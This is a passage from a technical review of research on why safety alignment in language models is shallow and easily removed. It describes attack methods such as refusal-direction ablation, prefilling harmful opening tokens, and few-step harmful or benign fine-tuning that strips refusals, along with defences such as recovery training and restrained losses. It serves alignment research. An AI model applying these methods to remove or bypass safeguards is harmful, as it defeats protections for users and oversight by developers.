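Later layers can produce a refusal when the second number is above zero. The first number, which carries the old computation, is unchanged by safety training. The disguised request is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model does not classify it as unsafe. It never triggers the weight change Δ*W*, so the model processes it as if safety training had not happened. Jain and colleagues found this pattern in the jailbreaks that worked on their models.

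They also varied the strength of the change, replacing *W* + Δ*W* with *W* + αΔ*W*. As α rose from 0 to 1, the internal states for safe and unsafe inputs moved apart. With α above 1, models that had received the weakest kind of safety training resisted jailbreaks better and did no worse on safe inputs. This is good evidence that Δ*W* causes the safety behaviour, at least in the artificial setting. The evidence from real models is weaker. They found similar separations in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but by comparing pretrained models with chat models, which differ in instruction tuning as well as safety training.

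The experiments did not include fine-tuning attacks, but the example shows how the account would explain them. An attack could reduce the 0.5 to zero or teach later layers to ignore the signal. Either change would be small and would leave the skills intact. The account has more trouble explaining why fine-tuning on harmless data also removes safety behaviour. The gradient for the 0.5 is proportional to *x*₂, which is zero for every safe request, so training on safe requests would never change it. The damage would have to occur in the layers that produce *x*₂ or in those that read the signal. Real models separate safe from unsafe requests less cleanly, so training on safe requests might still have some effect on the 0.5. But in its pure form, the null-space account has the same difficulty with benign fine-tuning as the view that safety depends on a few weights.

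### Toxic neurons that alignment leaves in place

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, trains a model on pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

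Before the DPO training, Lee and colleagues had found MLP neurons that promote swear words and insults. Each neuron has an input vector, which determines what activates it, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. DPO left both almost unchanged. Throughout the model, the cosine similarity between old and new weights (1 if two vectors point the same way) was above 0.99. The toxic neurons could still produce toxic words, but they were less active because slight changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the states that activate them. When the researchers made seven of these neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO.

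So DPO had not removed the old behaviour from this model. But the toxic neurons mattered less than the study suggested. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and on newer Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. They set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to the levels found after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

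The rest came from slight shifts in activity across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether each one's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups together lowered toxicity by more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and by about 85% as much in Llama and 94% as much in Gemma. The groups include, by definition, every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, so this large combined effect is not very surprising. It is better evidence that the change is spread across many neurons than that the four groups have distinct roles.

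The weights still moved very little in all four models, so the newer study supports the idea of a small change but counts against the idea that a few neurons hold it. The size of the change is hard to judge from the cosine alone, because a cosine of 0.99 allows a vector to move by 14% of its length, almost as far as deleting 2.41% of the weights would move a typical model. GPT-2 medium is also not a chat model, and it learned to continue sentences more politely, which is different from learning to refuse requests.

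### Directions that control refusal

The evidence on refusal itself comes mostly from the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the direction mentioned earlier in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and found the direction in each by subtracting the average internal state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Besides blocking the direction, they also added it, which made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

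If one direction controls so many refusals, an attack needs to change very little. That would help explain why refusals on many subjects vanish together and why a low-rank addition to the weights is enough to remove them. It also fits the view that safety training adds a single signal. Jain and colleagues found that, after safety training, one direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones.

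But some models evidently have other ways to refuse, because blocking the direction does not always stop them from refusing. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction blocked complied 79.9% of the time without its standard system prompt (the developer's written instructions, which here include safety guidelines) and only 22.6% of the time with it. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models.

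Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for these other ways in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Instead of comparing averages, they used gradients to look for directions that have the right effect on refusals and little effect on anything else. They found whole cones of them. A cone in this sense starts from a few directions at right angles to one another, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, and contains every mixture

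λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions.

Several directions in a cone might still control the same mechanism. Even directions at right angles can affect each other, since blocking one in an early layer may weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where blocking one leaves the strength of the others unchanged in every layer, and they found several that still influenced refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, blocking more of these together had a larger effect, which suggests that they control partly separate mechanisms. All the searches used the same target answers, so they may have missed other directions.

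*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but pushing along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core, and each kind has additional features.

Refusal depends on more than one direction, but a few directions would still be easy to disable. A five-dimensional cone occupies very few of the 5,120 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 14B's residual stream.

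It is less clear whether alignment creates these switches or uses ones that already exist. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning and alignment. They found that facts stayed in the same places. In Llama-3.1-8B, maps of the locations that mattered for recalling facts correlated at 0.98 or higher between the two versions. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also hardly changed, but the refusal direction did change. A refusal direction taken from the aligned model could influence refusal in the pretrained model, but one taken from the pretrained model worked poorly in the aligned model.

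Alignment changes refusal by more than amplifying an existing feature, though it may build on distinctions the model had already learned. According to *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), neurons linked to refusal in aligned Qwen3 models already respond differently to harmful and harmless requests before alignment. Alignment may mostly connect an existing recognition of harm to a new response, and a fine-tuning attack might then break that connection while leaving the recognition intact.

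### Elasticity

On all these accounts, further training happens to disturb a small change. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, as a stretched spring returns to its resting length. They call this tendency elasticity.

Suppose we align a model *p*₀ on a dataset *D*ₐ to get *p*₁. They define inverse alignment as an operation that uses a much smaller dataset to turn *p*₁ into a model *p*₀′ whose behaviour is within a small distance ε of *p*₀'s.

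The theory behind elasticity treats a language model as a tool for compressing text. If the model assigns a passage probability *p*, the passage can be encoded in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well. The compression rate γ is the length of the code divided by the length of the text, so training that lowers the loss also lowers γ.

Now let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the alignment data and *D*₃ the new data. Write *k* for |*D*₁|/|*D*₂|, which is very large, and *l* for |*D*₃|/|*D*₂|, which is very small. Ji and colleagues subtract each γ from a constant to get a normalised rate, γ₁ for the pretraining data and γ₂ for the alignment data. Their theorem is that, as the new dataset grows,

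dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*).

The symbol Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". Suppose a developer used a trillion tokens for pretraining and a billion for alignment, and a customer then adds ten million. Then *k* is 1,000 and *l* is 0.01. If the customer's data change the rate for the pretraining data by 0.00001, the rate for the alignment data changes by about 0.01, times the unknown constant. In the spring analogy, the pretraining spring is 1,000 times as stiff as the alignment spring, so the same force stretches it a thousandth as far.

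The proof represents all possible answers as paths through a branching tree and assumes that a model of limited size captures only the top levels. It also assumes that the three datasets are statistically independent and that the probabilities of their answers follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are far more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory, but the assumption that matters most for attacks is that the developer trains the model on all three datasets together.

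### The experiments on elasticity

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to train a model back to an earlier stage than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three stages. They then trained later versions on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers written by later ones. Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The loss could also be lower because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict, so this is only weak evidence that fine-tuned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour.

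The other experiments are closer to an attack. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The models with more positive training started with better scores, lost them faster, and ended with worse scores than the others. The researchers call this rebound. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and then levelled off more. More pretraining had a similar effect in TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released versions from different points in its pretraining. Scores fell faster for the version trained on 3 trillion tokens than for the one trained on 2 trillion. A model with 72 billion weights also showed rebound.

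If these patterns hold generally, scale will not make alignment more durable. This agrees with TamperBench, where attacks broke the larger models as thoroughly as the small ones. The results are less clear evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because larger and longer-trained models may learn faster from any new examples, including negative ones. Also, if the models behaved like springs returning to the same resting length, their order should not change, yet the models with the most positive training ended lowest. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and found rebound again. A pull from both sides towards a neutral starting point could produce this, but so could a general tendency for new training to override the training just before it.

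### What the theorem leaves out

During a real attack, only the new examples produce gradients, so the size of the earlier datasets can matter only through how training on them changed the weights. A theorem about training on all the data at once does not describe those changes.

The content of the new data doesn't affect the theorem's prediction either. Because the theorem assumes that the three datasets are independent, it predicts that a thousand harmful answers and a thousand fresh refusals would have the same effect if their statistics were alike. In practice, harmful answers weaken the safety behaviour and refusals strengthen it, and even harmless datasets of equal size differ in how much they weaken it.

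The theorem does not predict the TinyLlama result. In the proof's formulas, dγ₂/d*l* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k* when *k* is large. With the alignment data and the new data held fixed, ten times as much pretraining would cut the effect on the alignment data to about a tenth. The effect on the pretraining data shrinks even faster, so the ratio between the two grows, but an attacker cares about the absolute effect on refusals.

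The sign is also a problem. The normalised rate is a constant minus γ, so it rises when compression improves, but Ji and colleagues interpret a rise as a deterioration. As written, the formulas imply that a little new data makes the model fit the alignment data slightly better. This can happen with unrelated data, which reduce the dominance of the pretraining set, but an attack makes the fit worse.

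The theorem is therefore best read as a metaphor for the difference in size between pretraining and alignment. It restates the fact that fine-tuning removes alignment before pretrained behaviour, but does not explain how a few gradient steps do this. The experiments do not depend on the theorem and deserve more weight.

Successful attacks do not quite meet the definition of inverse alignment. The models in the first demonstrations lost their refusals but still followed instructions more reliably than a pretrained model. Instruction tuning also uses far less data than pretraining, so if the size of a dataset decided what survives, instruction-following should be similarly easy to remove. It probably survives because nearly all fine-tuning examples consist of instructions and helpful answers, which reinforce it, while few contain refusals.

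Gong and colleagues also restored refusals with only a small dataset. This is hard to explain if models tend strongly to return to their pretrained behaviour, but it is what one would expect if the attack, like alignment, had made only a small change.

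## The view that alignment reaches only the first words of an answer

If alignment is a small change, it may mostly affect the opening words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that training changes the model's predictions mainly for the first few output tokens, just enough to start a refusal. Qi had also led one of the 2023 attack demonstrations, and in this paper the team tries to explain why those attacks needed so few steps.

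Refusals begin with very similar wording. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

### Measuring the change token by token

To compare an aligned model with its pretrained base at position *k* of an answer, researchers give both models the same request *x* and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of an answer, *y*₍<ₖ₎. Each model then assigns a probability to every token *v* that could come next. The per-token KL divergence is

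*D*ₖ = Σᵥ *p*(aligned)(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) · log [ *p*(aligned)(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) / *p*(base)(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ].

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they move apart.

Suppose an answer can start only with "I", as refusals do, or with "Sure", and the two models continue a given first token with the same probabilities. In both models, answers that start with "I" are harmful 5% of the time, and answers that start with "Sure" are harmful 90% of the time.

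| Model | Opens with "I" | Opens with "Sure" | Harmful answers | Divergence from base, first token | Divergence, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 80% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned | 99% | 1% | 6% | 1.54 | 0 |

By changing one prediction, alignment has reduced the share of harmful answers from 73% to 6%. An even smaller shift can have a large effect if the model always writes its most probable token. When the probability of "I" falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence is only 0.02, but the share of harmful answers rises from 5% to 90%.

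To compare aligned models with their base models, Qi and colleagues paired the HEx-PHI instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both the Llama 2 and Gemma families, the aligned and base models differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, 2025).

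If the later divergence stayed at 0.5 per token for 100 tokens, it would add up to 50, whereas five opening tokens at 1.8 add up to 9. Some of this later difference probably reflects style, because the aligned models have also had instruction tuning. The measurement shows that the change per token is largest at the start, but not that the rest of the answer is unchanged.

### Starting the answer for the model

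If alignment only needs to make a model begin its answer with a refusal, a base model given that beginning should also behave safely. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the first words of the refusal and letting base models continue.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
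| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining had evidently taught these models how to continue a refusal. Alignment could therefore make them refuse by changing only the first words of their answers, though this test does not show that it did.

The reverse test comes closer to showing that alignment reaches only the first words of an answer. When the researchers began Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (the share of answers given the worst rating) rose from near zero to 42.1%. With 40 tokens it was 57.0%. Most of the rise therefore came from the first five tokens, but some protection remained even after 40, since over two-fifths of the answers did not get the worst rating.

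Newer models have not clearly improved on this. In a similar test with different requests, Bach and colleagues recorded 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but 85.9% to 96.1% for three newer models from the Llama and Qwen families.

### Where fine-tuning pushes hardest

The fine-tuning loss is the sum of the losses on each token of the target answer. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the target token's logit is that token's probability minus one. In the example above, the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01, so a harmful training answer that opens with "Sure" produces a gradient of size 0.99 at that token. A later token that the model already expects with probability 0.9 produces a gradient of size 0.1.

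Qi and colleagues observed this in Llama-2-7B-Chat when they trained it on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study. The loss and gradients were much larger for the first few tokens, and the model's predictions soon changed most at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data produced large early gradients too. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples for a particular task often start directly with the answer. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, so training changes its first words strongly. Qi and colleagues suggest that this also changes how the model opens refusals. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it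 only to 25.5%. With database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

This explains benign fine-tuning better than the accounts based on isolated safety weights do. It also fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers does much less damage, since those answers begin the way the model's answers already do. Another result supports the idea that the first large training steps do the harm. When Qi and colleagues began with very small steps and increased them gradually, a practice called warm-up, attack success after training on the summaries was 3.8% instead of 23.4%. Warm-up made no difference to the attack with 100 harmful examples, which still reached 89.4% success.

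### Training on recoveries from a bad start

Qi and colleagues then tried to extend alignment beyond the first words of an answer. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to switch to the refusal after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in everyday questions with the model's own answers to preserve its other behaviour. After this training, the model diverged more from the base model at later positions in its answers, and it became harder to attack through its prompts and outputs.

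| Attack, without fine-tuning | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst answer across many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming tests barely changed. How many harmful tokens it could recover from depended on its training. A version trained to recover from at most five harmful tokens gave harmful answers 3.0% of the time after five tokens, but 41.8% after 40.

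Extra safety training alone does not account for this gain. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on plain refusals, and harmful openings of 25 tokens still succeeded 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% after recovery training. When the harmful passage came in the middle of a refusal instead of at the start, the recovery-trained model failed 18.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a model trained to recover from harmful passages at random points. A harmful passage can thus lead a model to produce harmful text from the middle of an answer as well as from the start, and training a model to recover from a harmful start only partly protects it against a harmful passage in the middle.

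Recovery training did much less against harmful fine-tuning. It lowered the success rate of the attack with 100 harmful examples from 88.9% to 55.2%. If fine-tuning attacks worked only because alignment is shallow, a model with deeper alignment should have resisted them better. However, the ability to recover may itself be a thin addition, which further training can remove in the same way as the original refusals.

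### Restraining change in the opening tokens

The most direct test of the view is to let fine-tuning change everything except the opening. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss for each example with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [ *p*(new)(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) / *p*(aligned)(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ] ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) and βₜ sets the strength of the restraint at position *t*. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the target token more probable than the original aligned model did. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is down to 0.02, so learning there has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, the value for tokens after the fifth, the weight is still 0.89. The first token had an intermediate β of 0.5.

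The table shows attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat after several kinds of fine-tuning. The last column is from a comparison in which every token had β = 0.5.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, after recovery training | Opening restrained | All tokens restrained equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 17.1% |
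| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 24.3% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

Restraining changes to the opening was the most effective defence against all three attacks, and the model still learned the ordinary tasks nearly as well. After training on the harmful examples, attacks on Gemma succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% under the ordinary loss. This is good evidence that the attacks depend heavily on changing the opening.

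The result is weaker evidence that only the opening matters. Restraining all tokens equally gave much of the same protection and reduced learning only slightly more. Restraining only the later tokens would have been a better test. The result also depended on warm-up. At the first step, the new loss has the same gradient as the old one, so a few large steps can break alignment before the restraint takes hold. Without warm-up, attack success was 29.1% for the harmful examples and 69.6% for the obedience examples. For the summaries it was 23.1%, no better than ordinary training, so the protection in that case came from warm-up.

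The method was much less reliable in a later test. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four newer models with LoRA on mathematics problems, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. They measured attack success on three sets of harmful requests, using the same judge model for all three. The table shows the results for two of the sets.

| Model | HarmBench, ordinary loss | HarmBench, opening restrained | StrongREJECT, ordinary loss | StrongREJECT, opening restrained |
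|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% | 34.5% | 63.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 42.5% | 89.5% | 26.5% |

The restraint helped every time, but only slightly on Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. The gap between 80.0% and 10.9% for the same Qwen model also shows how much the results depend on the choice of test requests.

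Their own method constrains about 50 words typical of refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", throughout the answer. It reduced attack success on HarmBench to between 0% and 29.5%. In a breakdown on Qwen, the largest single gain came from correcting the aligned model that served as the reference. That model assigns less probability to refusing once the start of a harmful training answer is in its context, so it is a poor reference for the rest of the answer. Shallow alignment can therefore undermine defences that use the aligned model as their reference.

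### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues argue that alignment reaches only the first words of an answer because training includes few answers that begin with harmful text. People who write example refusals do not begin them that way. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, which almost never begin harmfully once it reliably opens with a refusal. The preference data may also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes a preferred answer is often concentrated in its early tokens.

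Lyu and colleagues proved a theorem based on a related idea in June 2026. They call a base model autoregressively consistent if, after some position *t*꜀ in an answer, it gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, however small ε is. Once an answer is under way, such a model can continue it with near certainty, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer.

The proof starts from the fact that a near-certain prediction is hard to move. Let *A* be the matrix of derivatives of the next-token probabilities with respect to the logits. If the actual token has probability *p* > 1 − ε, then

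‖*A*‖² ≤ 1 − *p*² < 2ε.

For ε = 0.01, the size of *A* is below 0.14. The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits, so if the logits change at a rate of at most *C* as the weights move, the probabilities change at a rate of at most *C*√(2ε). Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient and change little with each step. After one step the model is slightly less certain, so the argument applies again with a slightly larger ε. If the steps are small enough in total, the late predictions stay close to those of the base model. The theorem covers both supervised training on refusals and DPO.

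The main assumption does not hold in the models that Lyu and colleagues measured. The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 gave the actual next token an average probability of around 0.5 at later positions. Lyu and colleagues regard this as a softer form of consistency, since ordinary language offers many ways to say the same thing. But probabilities respond most to changes in the logits when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. The effect could still exist in a weaker form, because an average of 0.5 may include many near-certain tokens.

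The limit on the total size of the steps is another difficulty, because it can also restrict how much the opening changes. Suppose the theorem guarantees that late predictions move by at most 0.01, and that early logits are no more sensitive to the weights than late ones. Under its conditions, the log-odds of any two opening tokens can then change by at most 0.2, but alignment changes them by about 6 in the "I" and "Sure" example. The theorem gives a plausible reason why late tokens move less at each step, but it does not show that training can transform the opening while leaving the rest almost unchanged.

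Bach and colleagues proposed in November 2025 that safety training is incomplete because gradients weaken at later positions in an answer. They argue that later tokens depend on longer chains of context, which dilutes the signal, and that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. However, their evidence comes from comparing finished models, not from measuring gradients during alignment. They count "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Because probabilities add up to one, there must be some base-favoured tokens wherever the two models' predictions differ, so finding them late in an answer is not in itself a sign of incomplete training.

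Penalising these tokens in further training reduced the success rate of harmful openings from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the rate of harmful answers after benign fine-tuning from 25.3% to 12.3%. This shows that the model can learn safer behaviour at later positions, whatever the reason it had not done so before.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, has a different explanation that does not need near-certain tokens. If *h*ₜ is the expected harm of the finished answer given its first *t* tokens, the contribution of position *t* to the gradient of expected harm is

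E[ Cov( *h*ₜ , ∇ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎) ) ].

Once the first words have determined whether the answer will be harmful, *h*ₜ is the same whichever token comes next. The covariance is then zero, so training to reduce harm produces no gradient at that position. This would be true even of a long apology whose individual words were quite unpredictable, a point on which this account differs from that of Lyu and colleagues. In the base-model experiment, only 1% to 2% of answers were harmful after "I apologize, but I cannot", which suggests that a few words do largely determine whether an answer is harmful.

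Neither argument implies that alignment must be shallow under other kinds of training. For example, *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering, and the divergence spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and reports high divergence throughout its answers to harmful requests.

### Output positions and weights

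The opening words are where the change appears, and the weights are what produces it, so the two kinds of account can both be true. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the divergence at position *k* is approximately

*D*ₖ ≈ ½ Δθᵀ *F*ₖ Δθ,

where *F*ₖ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions at that position respond to movement in each direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives the general form of this approximation. A small Δθ can therefore transform the first token and barely affect the rest, if it lies in directions to which mainly the first token is sensitive.

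No weights are reserved for the first token, though, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. In the equations of *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), training on one token changes the prediction at another to the extent that the gradients of their logits overlap. The greater importance of early tokens is better explained by another factor in the paper's formula, *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the answer will end up safe. This factor is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *q* is 0.99, so a prediction matters most while the outcome is still undecided. The paper also argues that early tokens matter more because short openings are individually more probable than long ones, but there are many more long openings, and the probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to one.

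On a combined account, a limited set of weights detects a harmful request and raises the logit of "I" above that of "Sure", and the pretrained model continues the answer from there. Deleting those weights, blocking the refusal direction and fine-tuning on harmful answers would all remove that difference. This would also explain why Wei and colleagues could not stop fine-tuning from removing safety by freezing the weights they had found, while restraining the first words of the answer often worked. Fine-tuning can produce the same output by changing different weights, and a restraint on the output applies whichever weights change.

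Two experiments could show that the accounts describe different mechanisms. One is to delete the safety-critical links and then give the model the opening words of a refusal. If the links only start refusals, the model should finish this one, as the base models did. If it complies with the request instead, the links affect more than the first words. The other experiment is to score the weights separately on the opening and on the remainder of each refusal. Wei and colleagues scored whole refusals that the model had written itself. The model probably gave its own openings a probability close to one, so much of the score may have come from later words. If the highest-scoring weights for the two parts hardly overlapped, and deleting those for the remainder also stopped refusals, the opening could not be the whole mechanism.

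There is already some evidence that this view does not fully explain why fine-tuning removes refusals, since making an answer open with a refusal restores only some of them. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that several fine-tuning attacks with harmless data fail if an aligned model writes the opening of the answer, but that another kind of attack succeeds even when the answer opens with a refusal.

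## The view that the curvature of the training loss makes drift unavoidable

Alignment may show mostly in the first words of an answer, but it is unclear why training on an unrelated task should disturb the weights that produce those words. A model with billions of weights can presumably learn to summarise dialogues in many ways that leave its refusals alone. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026), Springer, Lee and colleagues at Princeton University argue that training on harmless data may start in a safe direction, but the curvature of the training loss then bends its path towards the directions that safety depends on.

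### Why a random change should do little harm

Suppose a model has *n* weights and its safety behaviour is sensitive to movement in only *d* perpendicular directions. A random update favours no direction, so on average a fraction *d*/*n* of its squared length lies along the sensitive ones.

For a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, *d*/*n* is one seven-millionth. The length of a random update within the sensitive directions is the square root of that, or about 1/2,600, of its total length. It would therefore have to be about 2,600 times as long as an update aimed straight at those directions to move the model equally far along them.

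Springer and colleagues prove that random updates rarely deviate far from this average when *d* is large. Sparsity alone therefore implies that unrelated training is mostly harmless, which contradicts the experiments on benign fine-tuning.

The argument requires *d* to be tiny compared with *n*. Springer and colleagues cite the finding that removing about 3% of the weights destroys safety, but 3% is too large for this argument. If 3% of all directions were sensitive, a random update would have 3% of its squared length, or about 17% of its length, in those directions.

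Real training updates are not random. If the gradient already points partly into the sensitive directions, the model starts moving along them at once. The distance it moves along them grows in proportion to the training time *t*, and the harm in proportion to *t*². Fine-tuning on harmful examples presumably works this way. Springer and colleagues try to explain a harder case, in which the data are harmless and the gradient starts almost at right angles to every sensitive direction.

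### Measuring sensitivity

They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix. For a safety-related request *x*, imagine sampling an answer *y* from the aligned model and computing *s* = ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*), the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to all *n* weights. The matrix is the average of *s* times its own transpose over many requests and answers:

*F* = E[ *s sᵀ* ].

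The eigenvectors of *F* are *n* directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue λⱼ, which measures how strongly the model's answers respond to movement along it. The quadratic approximation from the previous section, applied to whole answers, then splits into one term for each direction. If a small update Δθ moves the model a distance *a*ⱼ along direction *j*, the harm is approximately

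½ Δθᵀ *F* Δθ = ½ (λ₁*a*₁² + λ₂*a*₂² + … + λₙ*a*ₙ²).

Moving the weights by 0.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 100 causes a harm of 0.5, while the same movement along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 causes a harm of 0.00005.

"Harm" here means the KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models' answers, averaged over safety-related requests. It counts any change in those answers, even if the model only words its refusals differently or refuses more often. A high value therefore does not necessarily mean the model has started to comply.

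### How the path bends

Write *g* for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start of training, and *H* for the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Let *P* be the projection onto the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues define an "Alignment Instability Condition" with three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity. The *d* largest eigenvalues of *F* are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
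2. Initial orthogonality. The gradient starts almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so ‖*Pg*‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling. As the weights move along the gradient, the gradient itself turns towards the sensitive directions. Formally, ‖*F*^½ *P H g*‖ ≥ γ, where *F*^½ multiplies each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let safety ignore the first weight, *u*, and be very sensitive to the second, *v*, with an eigenvalue of 100. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

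*L* = −*u* + 0.2*uv*.

The gradient is (−1 + 0.2*v*, 0.2*u*), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so training at first increases *u* and does not change *v*. Once *u* is above zero, the second component, 0.2*u*, is also positive, and training begins to lower *v*. After a short time *t*, *u* is about *t* and *v* is about −0.1*t*². The harm is ½ × 100 × *v*², or about 0.5*t*⁴.

| Training time *t* | Movement in *u* | Movement in *v* | Harm |
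|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.004 | 0.0008 |
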